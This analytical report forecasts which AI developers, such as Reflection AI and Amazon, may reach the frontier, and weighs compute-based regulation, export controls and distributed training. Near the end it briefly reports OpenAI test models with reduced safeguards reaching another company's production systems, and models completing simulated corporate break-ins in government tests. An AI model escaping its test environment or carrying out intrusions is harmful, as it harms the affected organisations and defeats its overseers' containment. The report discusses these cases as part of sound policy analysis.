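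The next forecasts to score come from scaling01, who projected from recent trends that Moonshot would pass Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027, but that Chinese models would never catch up on the Epoch index. On the Epoch index, the trend has Chinese models reaching the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That would be a lag of 11 months, compared with under six for K3. K3's lag is the time since the leaders reached its level, while the 11-month lag estimates how long a follower will need to reach the leaders' level, which grows when the leaders speed up.

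## Turning the evidence into a probability: a worked example

Reflection AI, the American start-up that released Beam in October 2026, is a useful case because the evidence is mixed. It has money, chips and experienced founders, but its first model was well behind the leaders. The question is whether it will pass the six-month test by the end of 2028. The probabilities below illustrate how to combine the evidence, and another careful forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

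### How often listed organizations arrived

The AI companies already discussed give a rough starting rate. The table sorts them by whether they owned or could use at least 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and by whether they passed the six-month test between January and August 2026.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave |
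| Not listed | Moonshot, Z.ai and one other developer | Apple, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and many more |

Five of the nine listed organizations (56%) reached the frontier. With only nine cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 21% to 86%. Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if each organization's result were independent of the others'.

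The screen also looks better than it should because the cutoff of 500,000 was chosen after the results were known. The number in the bottom right cell is arbitrary too, since it depends on which companies are counted. Adding a thousand companies that never tried to build a model would make the screen look almost perfectly accurate without making it more useful.

Reflection belongs in the bottom row, so the 56% doesn't apply to it. Nobody knows how many organizations that row should contain, so a forecaster can't calculate a rate for it and has to estimate the probability from what is known about the company.

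### Wording the question

The question needs an index, a date on which to read it, and a rule for takeovers. Suppose it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as it stands on March 31, 2029, and counts the best publicly available version of each model. A model qualifies if Reflection trained it, either as an independent company or as a distinct unit of a company that has bought it.

The main Artificial Analysis index would be a poor choice. FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 30 on it in October and 18 in November, although the model hadn't changed. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests and moved 60% of the index to private questions or answers. The company also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one scale and would be a sensible fallback if Epoch stopped publishing.

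### Enough money: 55%

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, by FutureSearch's count. That includes $2 billion from a round Nvidia led in October 2025 at an $8 billion valuation (Axios, 2025) and $2.5 billion from a round that closed in April 2026. Its contracts with SpaceX and Nebius cost about $2.1 billion a year.

Based on the earlier estimate of entry cost, Reflection would need roughly $7 billion to $17 billion to stay within six months of the leaders until mid-2028. Mid-2028 is a better target than the deadline because one qualifying release is enough, and each month of delay makes that release more expensive. If Reflection has $2.5 billion left, it needs another $4.5 billion to $14.5 billion.

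FutureSearch's forecast, which appears to be automated, has a median of $8.9 billion in new capital. Interpolating between its percentiles gives a 69% chance of raising at least $4.5 billion and a 35% chance of raising at least $14.5 billion. Valuations point to similar odds. If rounds stay at 10% to 20% of valuation, a $4.5 billion round requires a valuation of about $23 billion to $45 billion, and Reflection is already valued at $25 billion. A $14.5 billion round would require a valuation of at least $73 billion. A central estimate of 55% is reasonable, with 35% and 70% as the low and high cases.

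### Compute delivered in time: 80%

Reflection already has chips running, so it doesn't have to wait for a new data center. Its $2.1 billion a year is about 9% of what Anthropic was probably spending on R&D compute in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the 10% at which a capable follower has a fair chance.

The hard part is staying near a tenth, because Reflection would need several times as many chips by 2028 if Anthropic keeps growing at its current rate. SpaceX could also cancel its contract with Reflection before then. But a lab with enough money can usually find another supplier, possibly with help from Nvidia, which has invested $800 million in Reflection. The low and high cases are 65% and 90%.

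### Successful execution: 40%

Beam is the best evidence of what the team can do. It roughly matched a three-month-old Z.ai model that had already missed the six-month limit, so Beam was probably at least nine months behind the frontier. Beam scored 18 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of how well the training went. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took

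$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^9) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3. Reflection ran 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million on chips less than half as fast, partly because it did much of the arithmetic in a quicker 8-bit format.

Reflection's chips averaged 18% of their peak speed while training, and only 77% of the time went to work that ended up in the model. Multiplying these gives an effective rate of 14%. Outsiders usually assume 40%, so a forecaster who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run would have overestimated Beam's compute almost threefold.

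The run improved as it went on, though. It recovered from interruptions 103 times, about five times a day, but after a set of fixes the productive share of time rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. The finished base model also performed as Reflection had predicted from much smaller models. That matters because a lab that can extrapolate from small runs wastes less money on large ones.

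Reflection then spent about 7 million chip-hours on reinforcement learning, more than twice as many as on pretraining. It reports that scores showed no sign of a plateau, which suggests that more compute would help. A larger model is already in training.

The founders' experience suits a company that relies on reinforcement learning. Misha Laskin led reward modeling for Google's Gemini and Ioannis Antonoglou co-created AlphaGo, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* (2025). Pretraining at scale was newer to the team, which has now done it once.

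Serious attempts have succeeded 30% to 60% of the time. Reflection probably has time for two or three more models, but it must cut its lag by at least a third while the leaders keep improving. That supports an estimated 40% chance of success, assuming it has the money and chips. The low and high cases are 25% and 55%.

### Still trying at the date: 75%

Reflection says it wants to build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone, which would require frontier models. *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* (Olson, 2026) describes a different ultimate goal, an "AI factory" that institutions would use to build their own systems from Reflection's models and their own data. That could be a good business without a frontier model, since a cheaper model trained on a company's own data can match the best general ones on some tasks. Laskin has said only that reaching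 the most advanced capabilities will take time.

A takeover is the more immediate risk. In October, Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*). It could also do an "acqui-hire", taking the staff and technology without a lengthy review. FutureSearch found no reported outcome by November 25. An acqui-hire would probably end Reflection as a separate developer, whereas a larger investment would make it stronger. An estimate of 75%, with a low case of 60% and a high case of 90%, allows for both possibilities.

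### The result

Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last column shows the effect of moving one condition from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their central values.

| Condition | Low | Central | High | Forecast if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 35% | 55% | 70% | 8% to 17% |
| Compute delivered in time | 65% | 80% | 90% | 11% to 15% |
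| Successful execution | 25% | 40% | 55% | 8% to 18% |
| Still trying at the date | 60% | 75% | 90% | 11% to 16% |
| **All four** | **3%** | **13%** | **31%** | |

Execution affects the result most, followed closely by money. Because the factors are multiplied, each one's influence depends on the ratio of its high value to its low value, and execution has the largest ratio at 2.2. The overall range of 3% to 31% is wider than a forecaster should believe, because reaching either end would require all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

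As a rough check, the historical success rate implies a 15% to 30% chance by the end of 2028 if half of the eventual successes come within two years. Given Beam's weak start, 15%, the bottom of that range, is a reasonable final forecast.

FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5% chance of having the top open-weight model on the main Artificial Analysis index before 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, since FutureSearch's question closes a year earlier and requires first place among open models. The choice of cutoff matters more, because with a twelve-month limit, a new model from Reflection would need less money and skill to qualify. Raising the probabilities of the first three conditions to 70%, 90% and 75% gives an overall probability of about 35%.

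### When the factors depend on each other

The multiplication works only if each number is conditional on the ones before it. Forecasters often estimate each factor without assuming that the earlier conditions were met, then multiply the results. This usually makes the answer too low, because success in one area helps with the others. A strong model attracts investors, whose money buys chips, and gives staff a reason to stay.

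Suppose there is a 40% chance that Reflection's next model is strong and a 60% chance that it is weak. The table gives the chance of each condition if the model is strong and if it is weak.

| Condition | Strong next model | Weak next model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 85% | 35% | 55% |
| Compute delivered in time | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Successful execution | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Still trying at the date | 90% | 65% | 75% |
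| **Product of the column** | **51%** | **3%** | **13%** |

The four averages are the same as the central estimates used above, and multiplying them gives 13%. But the correct probability is 40% of 51% plus 60% of 3%, which is 22%. Multiplying the averages gives an answer that is nine percentage points too low, even though every average is right.

Factors can also work against each other. If Nvidia bought Reflection, money would stop being a problem, but Reflection might stop building its own general-purpose models. Four conditions are enough for this forecast, and splitting it into more steps tends to make the answer too low. Each extra step at 80% cuts the answer by a fifth, and people seldom choose numbers close enough to 100% for steps that are nearly certain.

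### Amazon, where money is nearly certain

Amazon needs the same four conditions, but the uncertainty lies elsewhere. Money gets 98% and compute 95%, because Amazon already owns millions of H100e. The main doubt is whether it will make a serious attempt when it can rent those chips out. The starting range for that is 30% to 55%, and Amazon's rental income is a reason to stay near the bottom, at 35%. If it does make one, its money and its existing lab justify a 50% chance of success by the end of 2028. The result is

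$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.35 \times 0.50 \approx 16\%$$

Amazon's forecast is almost the same as Reflection's 15%, but different news should change it. Raising the chance that Amazon tries from 15% to 60% raises the forecast from 7% to 28%, while raising the chance that it has enough money from 95% to 100% adds less than one point. A forecaster should therefore ignore most news about Amazon's capital spending and look for signs that Amazon has given its own lab a very large cluster.

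### Many unlikely candidates

Reflection and Amazon are unusually strong candidates. Most others deserve only a few percent each, and a forecaster may be tempted to leave them out. Together they can matter a great deal. If *n* candidates each have an independent probability *p*, the chance that at least one arrives is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For twenty candidates at 3% each, this is 46%. It falls to 18% if the true value of *p* is 1% and rises to 64% if it is 5%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% candidate from a 5% one, so it is safer to check the total against an estimate of how many such entrants arrived in past years.

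The candidates aren't independent either. Most of them would benefit if someone published a cheap new training method, and most would suffer if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models. Suppose there is a 20% chance of conditions that give each candidate an 11% chance, and otherwise each has 1%. The average is still 3%, but the chance of at least one arrival falls to

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.89^{20}) + 0.8 \times (1 - 0.99^{20}) \approx 33\%$$

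The expected number of arrivals is 0.6 with or without correlation. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one candidate arrives, but if one does, others are more likely to arrive too. Given at least one arrival, the expected number is 1.3 if the candidates are independent and 1.8 in the correlated case. With perfect correlation, all twenty would succeed or fail together, and the chance of any arrival would be 3%.

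Competition has the opposite effect. If the candidates were all bidding for the one large cluster left to rent, at most one could succeed, and the chance that one did would be 60%. Shared conditions probably matter more than competition in AI, so the 46% figure, which assumes independence, is more likely too high than too low.

### Events that should change the forecast

Deciding in advance which events would change a forecast, and by how much, makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news afterward. The table starts from Reflection's 15%.

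| Event | What changes | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection raises $5 billion or more | money rises to 85% | 23% |
| SpaceX cancels and no replacement is in sight | compute falls to 40% | 8% |
| Nvidia hires the founders and most of the staff | still trying falls to 5% | 1% |
| The next model trails by less than eight months | evidence of execution | 41% |
| The next model trails by eight months or more | evidence of execution | 8% |

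The last two rows use Bayes' rule in its odds form, which multiplies the odds before the news by the ratio of how likely the news was in each case. Suppose a Reflection that eventually passes would have a 60% chance of a next model less than eight months behind, and one that never passes would have a 15% chance. The ratio is 4, so

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times \frac{0.60}{0.15} \approx 0.71$$

Odds of 0.71 to 1 equal a probability of 41%. The three rows above hold everything else fixed, which probably makes the changes too small. Investors who put in $5 billion may have seen an early version of the next model, so a big funding round is also weak evidence of good execution.

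A forecast also needs regular reviews, because a lack of news is evidence too. It takes about six months to go from starting a final training run to releasing the model, so Reflection's chance should drop close to zero if it has no large run under way by the middle of 2028, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

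$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if Reflection never passes the test and 0.7225 if it does. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A single result is weak evidence of who forecast well. If Reflection fails, someone who said 3% gets a better score (0.0009) than someone who said 15%, even if 15% was correct. In that case the 15% forecaster would do better on average, with an expected score of 0.128 against 0.142, but the difference is so small relative to luck that detecting it reliably would take about 140 independent questions of this kind.

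A forecaster won't have 140 cases like Reflection to score. Forecasting the individual conditions gives them more questions to score, some of which will be answered sooner, such as whether Reflection will raise another $5 billion by the end of 2027, whether SpaceX will still be supplying it, and how far its next model will trail. Scoring these separately also helps to identify which part of the forecast was wrong, since a forecaster who is too optimistic about money and too pessimistic about the team can still get the final answer right.

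## Using the forecast in compute-based rules, and preparing for surprise entrants

Legislators make this kind of forecast, at least implicitly, whenever they decide which developers a rule will cover. In 2024 Belfield argued that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because frontier training needs so many chips and so much power. Belfield also named developments that would weaken the argument, including large efficiency gains and better ways of training across many sites. Eight developers passed the six-month test in 2026, which is within Belfield's range, but they include Moonshot and Z.ai, which are far smaller than the world's biggest companies.

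### What each kind of rule assumes

The EU's AI Act treats training compute as a fair guide to capability, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. Developers must assess and reduce that risk. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI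 and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and several of the followers are close to it. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain V4 Pro, 3% below the threshold. Reflection used a third of the threshold to pretrain Beam, then used more than twice as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning. If each of those chip-hours delivered as much compute as in pretraining, the total was 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts compute used to improve a model after pretraining, so both models probably fall just above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it, so the EU can cover an unusually efficient newcomer.

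American states chose a higher threshold. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a third state law, in Illinois, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

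Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on the same assumptions, and the threshold would have missed some important models, including GPT-5. The revenue test has gaps too, since Moonshot's sales were running at about $300 million a year in June 2026 and Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell. These mistakes would matter more if the laws required more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls required transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

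The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, covers six companies by name: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord created no legal duties. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors' work has no deadline.

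A list of names works only if the leaders are known and stay the same. The five signatories that develop leading models all passed the six-month test in 2026, so the list was good when they signed. It leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, which also passed, and possible entrants such as Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection. If 75% to 90% of frontier developers keep their place each year, only three or four of those five will still qualify in two years.

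Export controls on chips assume that nobody can reach the frontier without many advanced chips and that governments can control who gets them. The supply chain makes control look feasible. Belfield notes that many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear dual-use good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Yet ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up about half of the compute available to Chinese developers. The controls still matter, since China has only about an eighth of the world's AI chips and Moonshot dropped a large Indonesian deal after a new American rule on remote access. The controls seem to limit how much Chinese developers can train more than whether they can train a competitive model at all.

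Reporting by cloud providers could fill part of that gap, because a provider can see a large job before a model exists. A 2023 American executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 20,000-chip cluster that Moonshot reportedly used would have fallen far below that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that efforts to identify cloud customers and monitor their workloads were moving too slowly. Belfield suggests sending auditors anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers, which would reveal a big training run without exposing its contents.

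### How many models will cross the thresholds

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number by estimating the world's total AI compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their calculation has four steps.

1. Total compute used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3, from the growth of past training compute. The lower figure counts three times as much.
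2. Training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Inference, experiments and other uses take the rest.
3. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the training compute. Those in the next tenfold range get about 9%.
4. The largest run uses between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, while the largest model of 2024 accounted for about 10%.

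They then drew models at random from each size range until that range's compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, and the last row counts only models released that year.

| Models | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
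| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number above 10²⁵ FLOP rises by more each year, from 22 new models in 2025 to 48 in 2028, although the percentage growth slows. The last row stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 onward, and a short calculation shows why. If a tenfold larger size range gets ten times as much compute, each range contains about the same number of models. When the largest run uses a share *s* of the year's training compute, the number within a factor of ten of it is roughly

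$$N \approx \frac{\ln 10}{s}$$

If the largest run's share is 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 15 models a year. Total compute isn't in the formula, so the count doesn't change as compute grows, but this relies on the assumption that the largest run's share stays constant. A share of 10% gives 23 models, and 5% gives 46. A regulator planning for 15 models a year should be able to handle twice that.

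#### How the forecast has done

Kumar and Manning ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with Epoch AI's database. Their median estimate for 2023 was four AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which matched the actual number. All 24 of the historical counts they checked fell within the 90% ranges. This is weaker support than they suggest, because they used data from 2017 to 2023 to build the model. Several of the counts were also zero, which made them easy to get right.

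Epoch had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the forecast's median of 23, although the forecast used the actual size of that year's largest model. By April 2025 there were about 30, including two above 10²⁶ FLOP. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its range of 32 to 64.

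Testing the 2026 forecast is harder because developers have mostly stopped disclosing compute. The assumption most likely to cause errors is the share of compute that goes to training. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024, far below the assumed 40%. The size of the share may not matter much, since Kumar and Manning start from past training totals, but their forecast will be too high if the share keeps falling.

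The figures also don't translate directly into a number of regulated companies. One developer can release several models above a threshold, and some models will never be available in Europe or America. But companies that modify a model could acquire duties of their own. Epoch's database also misses less prominent models, though few near the frontier.

The EU's capacity looks small compared with any of these numbers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the median is right and every model is in scope, a team of that size would have two models per person at the end of 2026 and almost five by the end of 2028.

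### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to comply with, because a developer can work out whether a planned run will cross it. But it covers more models every year, including many well behind the leaders. The EU can change its threshold. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would soon brief member states on plans to do so. A July 2026 guide from compliancehub.wiki still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

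A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run keeps the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time, so developers know their status for that period. But one company's decision can change other developers' status. Grok 4's compute puts the threshold at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5 is just above it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and exempt any new model of GPT-5's size. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders can often only guess.

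The compute threshold should rise with the leaders' compute if the main concern is the newest abilities, which nobody has yet learned to defend against. If a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold should fall, because algorithms keep improving. On the estimate used earlier, they become about 2.8 times as efficient each year, so 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 will achieve what almost 8 × 10²⁵ achieved in 2026. To keep covering the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by about two thirds every year, and the number of covered models would grow even faster than in the forecast.

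No single compute threshold can serve for both notification and expensive duties such as audits. A sensible compromise is a low, fixed threshold for notification, which requires little work from developers, and, for the expensive duties, a higher one that moves with the leading developers' compute. Kumar and Manning similarly propose lighter burdens for less risky models.

### Regulating companies instead of models

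Final training runs take only 10% to 23% of the R&D compute at the three developers with usable figures. A rule based on one model's compute therefore leaves out most of what a company can do, including research that makes its next model cheaper to train. A rule based on the company avoids arguments over which runs belong to which model, and can cover models the company never sells. It also fits the forecasting method better, because chips, money and staff belong to organizations.

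A New York bill introduced in October 2026, RAISE Act 2.0, would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the aim is to include well-funded companies with no public product. Safe Superintelligence would qualify once it had spent about half of the $2 billion it raised in the year to mid-2025. The bill would also require quarterly reports on how much of a company's AI research is automated, and let the state limit the compute used for training and automated research.

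The spending test is well below the cost of entry, about $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion a year in late 2026, so it should include most serious contenders. But it would have missed DeepSeek in 2024, when the R&D compute behind V3 cost perhaps $25 million to $58 million. Spending is also easy to misjudge when a backer supplies the chips. If Alibaba charges Moonshot little for its cluster, Moonshot's accounts will understate the resources it is using.

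Rules for companies can also cover too many of them. Apple would meet any size threshold, but it buys its most capable models from Google. The simplest solution is to cover companies that have both a large budget and some evidence of frontier development, while keeping a compute threshold for the occasional small company that trains a very large model.

### How surprise entrants arise

Each route in the table can bring a developer to the frontier without triggering some of the rules above.

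| Route | Rules most likely to miss it | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | compute thresholds | a small model that does far better than its compute would suggest |
| Distillation | compute thresholds, chip export controls | heavy, systematic use of a leader's model |
| Unreported compute | company-size rules, chip export controls | an investor with spare chips, power contracts, chip orders |
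| Training across many sites | reports from individual data centers or cloud providers | several leases at once, orders for long-distance fiber |
| Models kept for internal use | rules triggered by sales or release | large chip contracts and research hiring with no product |

Efficiency gains are the hardest to predict. A method that cuts the compute needed tenfold delivers more than two years of progress at the usual rate all at once. The best sign is often a modest model with surprisingly good results, especially if its developer is hiring people to run large clusters. Once the method is public, the forecaster should raise the estimated chances of every capable follower, as with reasoning models in late 2024.

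The company selling the teacher model has the best evidence of distillation. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributed to Chinese labs, but a regulator would not have known about them unless Anthropic reported them. Distillation may cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, and a compute threshold doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher.

Construction and power contracts are more useful for identifying leaders than followers. A one-gigawatt site takes one to two years to build and is visible in satellite images. A cluster of 20,000 H200s, like the one Moonshot reportedly used, needs only about 29 megawatts if its servers draw as much power as H100 servers, and it can fit inside a cloud company's existing buildings. For a cluster of that size, ownership ties and job advertisements are more informative than satellite images.

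Models kept for internal use can cause harm before anyone outside the company knows they exist. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the human decisions behind the reduced safeguards and the poorly isolated test environment. The EU requires developers to give notice during development, which helps with such models. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither requirement helps with a company that no rule covers yet.

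### Training across many sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model in more than one place. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several data centers that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many volunteers or companies contribute chips, and ideally no central body is in charge.

Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. This used to require very fast connections, but newer methods cut the communication needed by a factor of up to 500. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips on different continents that synchronized every 38 minutes over ordinary internet connections.

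Training across several data centers widens access, because a group without a large one can pool smaller ones, but it is still far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Models trained this way scored lower than others of similar size, although their developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked. By mid-2025 the best-known start-ups in the field had raised a combined $145 million or so, slightly less than Reflection pays SpaceX in a month.

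The largest companies also benefit from the same methods. Kryś and colleagues expect them to quickly adopt any that are useful, and to use them to avoid needing several gigawatts of power in one place. These companies can also afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Pooling chips changes where the computation happens but doesn't reduce how much a frontier model needs.

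Training across many sites is more worrying for oversight than for competition. A threshold based on a model's total compute still applies when the run covers ten sites, but it is harder to enforce if each cloud provider sees only a fraction of the work, because providers would have to share information to notice the run. Fully decentralized training would leave nobody to register, inspect or order to stop, although no project had achieved that by 2025. For the next two years, a regulator should worry more about a known company using several sites than about volunteers overtaking Google.

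### Whether compute rules buy enough time

The best argument for compute rules is that the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first at companies that any reasonable threshold would cover. In joint British and American tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in at a company once in ten attempts. The strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten, with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. A government that watched only the leaders would have learned what these models could do before the skill spread.

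The opposing argument is that the warning lasts only months. K3 trailed by about four months in general capability, and once people have downloaded an open-weight model, rules on its developer can't remove those copies. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that autonomous break-ins at weakly defended companies are no longer limited to a few closed models. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, with a full attempt costing about £65.

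Gundlach and colleagues argue that policy needs rethinking because models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. The short lag between the leaders and well-funded followers is a stronger argument against compute-based rules than the model in the Gundlach paper, which leaves out most research costs.

A few months is long enough to fix a known software flaw, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can repair them. It is far too short to write a new law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and its duties begin in 2027. Compute thresholds are therefore useful for seeing new abilities early if the response is ready in advance, but much less useful for keeping those abilities from spreading.

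### Preparing for developers that nobody listed

The forecast is useful for deciding where to set thresholds, how many testers to hire and which companies to contact early, but a probability makes a poor legal trigger. A company can check whether it has used 10²⁶ FLOP, but it can't comply with a regulator's estimate that it has a 15% chance of reaching the frontier, or easily challenge it.

The forecast also has to use the same test as the rule. Reflection has perhaps a 15% chance of passing the six-month test by the end of 2028, but it is much more likely to cross New York's compute threshold. The chips it rents from SpaceX could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months, even at the low efficiency it achieved with Beam. A regulator should therefore include Reflection when counting future registrations, but treat it as an unlikely source of new frontier abilities.

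Most companies on a watch list will never reach the frontier. If each has a 3% chance, a regulator will watch about 33 for every one that does, so watching each company has to take little effort. A quarterly look at funding, chip contracts, senior hires and job advertisements would be enough for most of them. Audits can wait until a company starts a large training run. If the regulator is notified at that point, it would have about six months before release, given how long training and testing usually take.

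Some entrants will still appear with no notice, so testers need spare capacity and agreed ways of getting access. The British and American institutes published preliminary results on K3 four days before the model was due to become available for download, partly because Moonshot had announced the date in advance. When anyone can download a model on the first day, defenders can use the tests only to learn what they are facing.

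To help with these cases, a regulator could add a capability trigger and test any newly released model that passes the six-month test, whatever its compute, budget or country of origin. This would come too late to influence training, but it would catch an efficient or distilled model that every other trigger had missed. If twenty candidates each have a 3% chance of reaching the frontier, the chance that at least one does is 33% to 46%, depending on how correlated their outcomes are. That is high enough to justify keeping a testing team free for a developer not yet on any list.
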